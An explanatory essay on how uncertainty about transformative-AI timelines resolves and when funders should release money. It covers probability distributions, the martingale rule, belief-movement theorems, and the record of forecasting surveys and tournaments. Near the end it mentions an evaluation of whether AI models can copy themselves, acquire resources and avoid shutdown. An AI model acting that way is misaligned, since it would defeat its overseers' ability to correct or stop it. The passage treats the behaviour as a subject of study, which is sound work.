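# How quickly uncertainty about transformative AI timelines resolves, and what should prompt funders to move money

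## What does it mean for uncertainty about AI timelines to resolve?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but philanthropic funders who care about both AI and slower causes have to plan around the date. They can spend money now on projects that take decades to produce most of their benefits, such as founding a research field, or on projects that produce results within a year or two, such as safety tests of the next AI models. They can also hold the money until the date becomes clearer. If transformative AI comes in 2028, most of the benefit of a slow project will come too late or no longer matter. But a funder who put everything into quick projects will have missed four decades of slower and possibly larger gains if it comes in 2070. Holding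 the money helps avoid both mistakes only if the funder learns something useful while waiting.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, gives a small example of this in the research group Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A book needs about five years to have real impact, including planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to take it up. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps roughly 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Someone with different timelines would get a different percentage.

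### Timelines as distributions

In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI or another milestone arrives. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival has a 50% chance. Its 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval ends or never arrives. The annual probability of arrival is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by the end of year t, the annual probability for that year is (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)).

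The condition "given that it has not arrived before" affects how steeply the probability falls over time. Ord takes a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AI to advance quickly, and splits it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The drop from 35% to 13% is almost two thirds, but the decline is much smaller once the condition is applied. Anyone who reaches January 2033 without the milestone has already ruled out 63% of the original probability, and 13 points is about a third of the 37% that remains. If the risk is spread evenly over the years of each term, the annual probability is about 15% from 2029 to 2032 and about 10% from 2033 to 2036.

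Most published timelines peak in the near future and have a long right tail, so any single number is misleading. Kokotajlo's peak was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Someone who stresses that the world could change within a few years can agree with someone who stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

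### How wide the distributions are

Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He is forecasting AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because plans made today mostly need to produce results before then.

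Other forecasters more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, though they define the threshold differently. Kokotajlo's milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, yet he left a 1 in 5 chance that the date would fall outside a range of more than two decades.

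*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from 20 April to 11 May, gives the most careful definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

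The 26 years from 2039 to 2065 cover only the middle half of the probability, so an 80% interval would be wider. These dates also leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does agree gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere after 2050. This arithmetic is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

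Some of these figures were soon out of date. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, very roughly estimated that research inside the AI company Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35 to 65% chance that his milestone would arrive before 2028. It also forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the post warns that it was written in haste and may contain modelling errors.

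Others moved in the same direction, but less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, but not by much. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

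The expert panel answered before any of this happened, so the survey's date may explain some of the gap between its forecasts and those of Kokotajlo's group. Different definitions explain another part, because a system could match top experts in a laboratory well before it was on sale at a tolerable price. But definitions probably do not explain most of the gap, because Kokotajlo's group requires the skill of top experts, a higher standard than the panel's 90th percentile, and still expects it decades sooner.

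### Three meanings of "resolve"

When people say that uncertainty about AI timelines will resolve, they may mean that the median will move, that the distribution will narrow, or that experts will come to agree. These can happen separately, and strictly speaking, only narrowing resolves uncertainty.

A median can move a long way without anybody becoming more certain. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at 2027 as of December 2022. By the time Ord wrote, it had moved later, to 2030, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Each change was a response to evidence, but it is hard to tell from the median alone whether anyone knew more at the end than at the start.

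Timelines can also narrow without moving much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo heads, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly but that its members felt "somewhat more confident". The group had tried three ways of predicting when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers, extrapolating from the length of coding task that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, still thought the combined model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered its probability of reaching that milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

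His caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. A distribution can narrow because forecasters have learned something or because they have become overconfident, and the two look alike from outside. Good evidence can also widen a distribution. The AI Futures Project, asked whether a year of data should reduce the uncertainty, said that it should on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up" because signs of slower progress spread the probability over more distant years.

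Experts can also come to agree without any of them becoming more certain. Ord compares forecasts from 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but by the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later and Erdil's earlier, bringing the two closer together. Ord thinks lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for everyone to keep a broad distribution, since a narrow one means assuming that one's equals are wrong. That reason would be much weaker if the experts converged, though they could still converge on a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

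The METR report shifted median timeline forecasts but did little to reduce disagreement. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

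A funder may not need all three. The decision on a particular grant depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives before the grant pays off. On Ord's figures, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a project that pays off at the start of 2028 has a 35 to 65% chance of coming too late, though their milestone is somewhat different. A change of that size could reverse a decision even if the distribution stayed just as wide. A narrower distribution can also leave a decision unchanged. If a funder's 80% interval shrank from 2050–2100 to 2070–2080, to use invented dates, the funder would know far more but would treat a ten-year project exactly as before.

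### Why even arrival may be disputed

Ord doubts that even the arrival of AGI will cleanly end the argument about timelines. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can see it and sensibly plan to rope themselves together once inside, but as the haze thickens around them they cannot say at which step they entered. He adds that AI may already be in the haze, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems count as AGI.

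A survey that October found the same thing on a small scale. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is too small and informal to rely much on the percentages. Still, researchers given the same definition during the same nine days disagreed about whether AGI already existed.

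The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Anyone can check this by polling the panel, but it gives the date when the panel recognizes AGI, which could be years after AGI first exists. With a sharper technical definition, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, the date could depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, which has little to do with how much AI has changed the world. Ord's threshold is closely tied to the consequences that matter, but it is hard to measure, and by the time nobody could dispute that AI had crossed it, a funder would have few useful choices left.

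### Signposts, trigger points and spending that can wait

Funders therefore need to watch for earlier signs that are easier to observe than the arrival of transformative AI. A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that should change beliefs about timelines. A trigger point is a level of a signpost, or of a probability, at which a funder has decided in advance to act. As a hypothetical example, a foundation might choose as its signpost an outside evaluator's estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and decide to release a fifth of its reserve for urgent work if the estimate reaches 2x. One weakness of such a plan is that the company under study may control what the evaluator can publish, as the redactions in METR's report show.

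How much money a funder can hold back while waiting for a signpost depends on what the money would buy. Spending is deferrable if postponing it loses little of its value and time-critical if postponing it loses a lot. The same cause can include both kinds. For example, a charity can usually wait a year to buy a piece of woodland, unless a developer has made an offer.

Whether spending is time-critical is separate from how soon it produces results. Founding an organisation is slow to produce results, but it can be time-critical because growth that starts later has fewer years to compound. Giving What We Can opened in 2009 and took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Ord also expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than they will be later, which makes early direct work in those fields more valuable.

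The case for waiting to spend the deferrable part of a budget depends on how much funders will learn in the next few years. One view is that they will largely know by the early 2030s whether transformative AI is near, so waiting a few years would let them make a much better decision. Ord thinks waiting will not help, because the uncertainty is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us".

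## How much can a few years of waiting teach in principle?

A funder who expects to know by the early 2030s whether transformative AI is near is also predicting that its probabilities will move far from today's values. Probability theory determines how far beliefs must move to remove a given amount of uncertainty, and it rules out some of the changes people expect in their own beliefs. But we can't use probability theory alone to predict how much evidence will turn up.

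### Changes of mind must average out to zero

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to transformative AI arriving by 2035 and will give probability q a year from now. The forecaster does not know q yet, but the average of its possible values, weighted by their likelihood, must equal p. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

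People often overlook that a forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next change in their confidence, even though the expected change is zero. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. They have a 99% chance of becoming one point more confident and a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident, which averages to zero.

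Carlsmith's AI example concerns the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though the same rule applies to arrival dates. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, still hypothetical when he wrote, will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their overall estimate today is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

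Estimates go wrong when people misjudge how they will react to new evidence. The same person might guess in advance that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise the risk to only 20%, which gives 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when the model appears. They expected the model, so the jump comes mostly from a mistake in the earlier estimate. Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. That implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed, and he realised he would be more worried than that if he were looking at one. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

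A foundation can make the same mistake with its money. If it is already confident that next year's models will be much better, and knows it would release its reserve once it saw them, it has most of the information it is waiting for.

The martingale rule also limits how often beliefs can rise sharply. The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. A funder who gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years should therefore give at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80% on that question. If it plans to act only once it reaches 80%, it should be at least 75% confident that it will never act.

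Repeated swings in a forecast are also unlikely. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster should assign at most about a 0.5% chance to their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Anyone whose timelines lengthen and shorten with each month's news is probably reacting to noise.

Carlsmith warns against applying these rules too strictly to real people. Someone who finds that an old estimate was badly wrong should correct it at once, even if the old estimate made such a large change look very unlikely. But a funder can often find that kind of error today by thinking harder or asking critics, without waiting for new evidence.

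### How much certainty a change of mind brings

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale rule to show that a consistent forecaster's expected movement in beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The paper measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the forecaster is certain. It measures movement from a probability of p to q as the square of the change, (q − p)².

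The proof is short. After the forecaster moves from p to q, the remaining uncertainty is q(1 − q), or q − q². The average of q is p, by the martingale rule. The average of q² is p² + V, where V is the average of (q − p)². The average remaining uncertainty is therefore p − p² − V, which is the original p(1 − p) minus V. Augenblick and Rabin note that a version of this result appeared in a footnote in 1977.

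Because changes in probability are squared, small ones count for very little. The table uses invented numbers for a forecaster who starts with a 50% probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and is equally likely to move up or down. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed for the upward move, which is how many times more probable the evidence must be if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 than if it will not.

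| Change | New probability | Uncertainty removed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40% or 60% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 20 points | 30% or 70% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 30 points | 20% or 80% | 36% | 4 |
| 40 points | 10% or 90% | 64% | 9 |

For a funder who starts at 50%, removing half the uncertainty takes a move of about 35 points, to 15% or 85%. If that funder says it will "largely know" in a few years, it is predicting strong evidence, at least five or six times more probable under one answer than the other. Smaller pieces of evidence can add up to this, but slowly. Five yearly moves of 10 points each, up or down, would remove about 20% of the uncertainty on average.

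The same relationship holds for dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected squared change in a forecaster's average date equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecast, which is the square of its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 years and the forecaster expects to revise the average date by about 5 years. The variance falls from 225 to 200, which leaves a standard deviation of just over 14 years. Halving the standard deviation would take revisions of about 13 years. This calculation doesn't work for timelines that leave some chance of AI never arriving, because they have no average date, so it is safer to ask whether AI will arrive by a particular year.

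Forecasters change their minds more than this theory allows. Augenblick and Rabin checked the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Price movements on the betting exchange Betfair came close to matching the reduction in uncertainty. AI timelines cover much longer periods than those forecasts, so the 20% may not apply to them. But a funder that uses past swings in its views to estimate how much it will learn will probably expect too much.

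### What a funder learns when nothing arrives

Even without other evidence, a funder would learn something each year from whether transformative AI had arrived. Kokotajlo's older probabilities, reported in Ord's Forethought essay, show how much. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later.

In the 28% of cases where AI arrives before the current term ends in January 2029, the funder finds out only when it arrives. By then, Ord writes, it will be too late for "all but the most knee-jerk responses". In the other 72% of cases, the funder divides each remaining probability by 0.72. The probability that AI arrives in the next term rises to about 49%, in the one after to 18%, and at any later time to 33%.

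These numbers imply that a whole term without transformative AI would be a reason for more urgency. The annual probability of arrival averages about 11% between the time Ord wrote and January 2029, and about 15% over the four years after that. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away when Ord wrote, and if nothing has arrived by January 2029, it would be early 2033, still about four years away.

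The funder would also be no more certain about the next term. The chance of arrival by January 2033 falls from 63% to 49%, so uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), rises slightly from 0.233 to 0.250. Averaged over all cases, uncertainty about this question falls by 23%, as the theorem requires, but the whole reduction comes from cases where AI has already arrived.

Ord's broader distribution gives a slightly better result. He gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. If the five years pass without arrival, the 50% should fall to 30/80, or 37.5%, which lowers uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), from 0.250 to 0.234, or about 6%.

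Whether non-arrival narrows a timeline depends on how the annual probability of arrival changes over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The median arrival date is then between six and seven years away, and the 80% interval runs from 1 to about 22 years away. After five years without arrival, the median and interval are still the same number of years away, so the dates have moved five years later and the distribution is just as wide.

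If the annual probability of arrival falls over time, as it does in timelines with a long right tail, each year without transformative AI makes the distribution of the remaining wait wider. It rules out some early dates but also makes distant ones more likely. Suppose the chance of getting through t years without arrival is 10/(10 + t). The median is then 10 years away, and the 80% interval runs from about 1 to 90 years. If five years pass without arrival, the chance of getting through another t years becomes 15/(15 + t), which puts the median 15 years away and the interval at about 2 to 135 years.

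If transformative AI has not yet arrived, further waiting reliably narrows the distribution of arrival dates only when the chance of arrival in the next year, given none so far, rises over time. Someone who knows a bus will come within 20 minutes, and considers every minute equally likely, has a 10-minute range left after waiting 10 minutes. Timelines would behave like this if AI had to arrive by some date or be ruled out, but the published distributions have no such deadline.

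These examples also explain why a consistent forecaster can expect a median date to slip later. The martingale rule applies only to the probabilities of fixed events, so it doesn't prevent a predictable shift in the median. On Kokotajlo's older numbers, the median had a 72% chance of moving from 2030 to about 2033 by the end of the current term in January 2029. In the other 28% of cases, AI would have arrived between 2026 and that date, so the median could move earlier by only a few years.

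### Evidence that comes before arrival

To make a better decision, then, a funder mostly needs advance evidence, meaning evidence of how near transformative AI is that appears while there is still time to act. Carlsmith describes a boat trip, an example he credits to Katja Grace, in which such evidence is only partly available. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and they know that a sign at one mile will tell them if there is none. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, the risk rises to 10%, because they now know there is a waterfall. If they cannot hear how big it is until they reach it, the risk will stay at 10% until the last moment.

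Car accidents give even less warning, since drivers rarely spend long thinking they will probably crash. AI progress is easier to observe than an approaching accident because companies release models and outsiders test them. But the tests might show that AI is improving without showing how much further it has to go.

If a question will eventually get a clear answer, Augenblick and Rabin's theorem implies that, whatever form the evidence takes, the expected sum of squared changes in a funder's probability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability today. Waiting cannot increase that total, so the value of waiting depends on how much of the movement comes before the last date on which the funder can usefully act.

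One of their examples shows how late it can come. A politician will win an election unless he commits a gaffe before polling day, and the only evidence is whether he has committed one yet. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances a little, and a gaffe reduces them to zero. A funder with no advance evidence about transformative AI would be in the same position. Each month without it would make the funder slightly more confident that it won't arrive by their chosen date, and they would learn otherwise only if it arrived.

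Advance evidence is useful only if it is much more probable when AI is near than when it is far off. To use invented numbers again, suppose a funder gives a 50% chance of arrival within four years and is watching for a result that has a 60% chance of appearing if AI is that near and a 30% chance if it is not. Seeing the result would raise the probability to 67%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 36%. On average, watching for this result would remove about 9% of the uncertainty. Watching for a second, equally informative result would bring the total to about 17%, but only if the two were independent. Two benchmarks that rise together because the same model improved would remove less.

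Ord's claim that waiting will not help therefore depends partly on how informative the signposts are. If none of them distinguishes short timelines from long ones much better than this one, he is right for practical purposes. But if a signpost is nine times more probable in one case than in the other, a funder would learn more from it in a year than from decades in which transformative AI does not arrive. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about AI itself, because probability theory allows both.

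### How good evidence can increase uncertainty

The theorem limits average uncertainty, but uncertainty can still rise in a particular case. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who starts at 50% and receives signals that are right three times out of four. The first signal moves the person to 75% or 25%. From 75%, a second signal has a 5/8 chance of raising the estimate to 90% and a 3/8 chance of returning it to 50%. In the second case, the person has learned something but is less certain than after the first signal. Any surprise that moves a confident forecaster back towards 50% has this effect. The November 2026 forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues also increased uncertainty, because it changed the chance of arrival before 2028 from unlikely to roughly even.

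Climate scientists have studied the problem for longer. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, use "disconcerting learning" to mean better knowledge that widens a probability distribution. They attribute it to surprising but inconclusive evidence in the paper's conclusions, which Curry (2013) reprinted in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*. They find that it occurs when the distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails, and most published AI timelines are at least lopsided. They expect uncertainty to fall eventually, once further evidence confirms the surprise. But a funder who can wait only three years might have to decide while its distribution is at its widest.

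Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, estimated how much 30 more years of data would reduce uncertainty about the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They simulated temperature and ocean records for 2020 to 2050 under different true values of that warming, and calculated what scientists would conclude from each record. When the true value was 3 °C, the middle 90% of scientists' estimated distribution became 42% narrower. Across all the values tried, it ended at between 40% and 109% of its original width, so in the worst case three decades of good data left scientists slightly less certain than at the start. High values were the hardest to learn.

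The same data reduced uncertainty about short-term warming much more. The range for warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled, after rising by 1% a year, shrank to between 33% and 44% of its original width, whatever the true value. Eventual warming is harder to estimate because part of it depends on the deep ocean, which responds over centuries, so a few decades of temperatures contain little information about that part.

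A funder watching AI could face a similar problem. A few years of data might show accurately how fast AI is improving at today's tasks but reveal much less about obstacles that nobody has reached yet. The comparison is loose, because AI changes much faster than the deep ocean and its developers can change course. Bauer and colleagues also used a simplified climate model, but their results show that how much people learn can depend on what the true answer is. A funder should therefore not assume that waiting will be equally informative whether transformative AI is near or far.

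Evidence can also move beliefs away from the truth. Hannart and colleagues distinguish this from a widening distribution and credit Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008) with naming it "negative learning". It can happen even when everyone reasons well. On Kokotajlo's older numbers, the chance of arrival by January 2037 starts at 76%. It falls to 67% if nothing has arrived by January 2029, and to 35% if nothing has arrived by January 2033. If transformative AI then came in 2036, a funder who had learned only from non-arrival would have updated correctly at every step but might have moved its money out of AI three years too soon.

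## How far have forecasts moved, and how much do forecasters expect to learn by 2030?

Published AI timelines have changed a lot in a few years. Within five years, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, went from about 50 years away to about 5. The forecasters clearly learned something, but it is harder to tell whether they became more certain.

A forecast can become narrower in years while leaving a funder less certain whether AGI will arrive before a project pays off. As a hypothetical example, suppose forecasters think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived before, and that over five years their median falls from 50 years away to 5. Their 80% interval shrinks from about 8 to 166 years away to about 1 to 17, making it ten times narrower. But the probability they give to AGI arriving within ten years of the first forecast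 rises from 13% to 50%, and uncertainty about that question, measured by p(1 − p), rises from 0.11 to 0.25. A funder who began a ten-year project at the time of the first forecast would go from being fairly confident that it would pay off before AGI to thinking the odds were even.

By the martingale rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 13% probability should expect at most about a 26% chance of ever raising it to 50%, so a change of this size is surprising but not extraordinary. The Metaculus crowd also changes over time, so some of the movement may have come from new people joining.

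Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general AI", a lower bar that one system can meet by passing a fixed set of tests. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Forecasters may have moved it only because the milestone hadn't arrived, without thinking that AI was slowing down. If the annual probability of arrival were constant, the median would have stayed 20 months away, and so moved by the 11 months that passed. If that probability fell over time, the median could easily have moved by 20 months or more. The actual change of 16 months lies between the two.

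AI researchers' forecasts have moved too. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 answers also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

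The same surveys asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. Machines that can do every task more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the dates should have been close. In 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The change in wording made about five times as much difference as a year of striking progress, which moved the forecast for tasks by 13 years. A shift of a few years in a survey like this should therefore carry little weight with funders.

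### One panel, nine months apart

Asking the same people the same question twice removes some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its panel in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels, which gave each participant a probability-weighted average level.

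Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's average barely changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than one level.

The 74% who counted as stable could still have changed their minds a good deal, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Among the other 26%, nearly as many sharply lowered their expectations as sharply raised them, after seeing the same nine months of AI progress. Either the evidence was ambiguous enough to support both reactions, or many of these people were answering a vague question differently on a different day. Neither explanation suggests that the panel learned much about AI's effect by 2040.

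Forecasters moved somewhat towards agreement, though not necessarily towards certainty. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 to level 8.

Levels 9 and 10 come closest to transformative AI, and in 2026 the experts gave them a combined probability of 35% on average. By the p(1 − p) measure, that is 91% as uncertain as an even chance. The average doesn't show whether the experts were individually unsure or disagreed with one another. Every expert might have said 35%, in which case the experts themselves are waiting for evidence. Or a third of them might have been nearly certain that AI would reach those levels and the rest nearly certain that it would not, in which case a funder is uncertain because they don't know whom to believe.

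The panel also made a short-term forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the panel had expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

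### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

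Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
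| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had predicted 2035 and experts 2030, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

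Advances in the same language models raised the scores in all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. A funder comparing AI with slower causes therefore can't correct both sets of forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts say.

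Forecasts for a single year have sometimes done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and an actual score of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. They did worst on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The forecasters and tests were different from those in 2022, so the comparison is loose. But the tournament's AI forecasts did not stay accurate for three years, which is what someone deciding whether to wait that long would need.

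Individual superforecasters and experts were less accurate across the 38 questions than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it still showed no advantage over continuing the trend.

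The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy about 2025 and their views of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Three years of results therefore give funders little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust.

But this test was unlikely to find a strong correlation, because superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, and the scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. On the AI questions alone the experts did better, and the tournament's AI experts were also more worried. Their median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters. That is weak evidence in favour of the more worried group, because it compares only two groups on four related results, and someone can be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

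### Asking people what would change their minds

The tournament also gave participants four months and incentives to share their best arguments with each other, but neither side persuaded the other much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger, Rosenberg and others then looked for events that would persuade people where arguments had failed.

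In April and May 2023, researchers recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a structured project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who saw little chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The other 11, AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, thought the chance was substantial. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

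Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

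Participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might change someone's mind, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants gave the probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it occurred. The researchers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe should be if it didn't occur.

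One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

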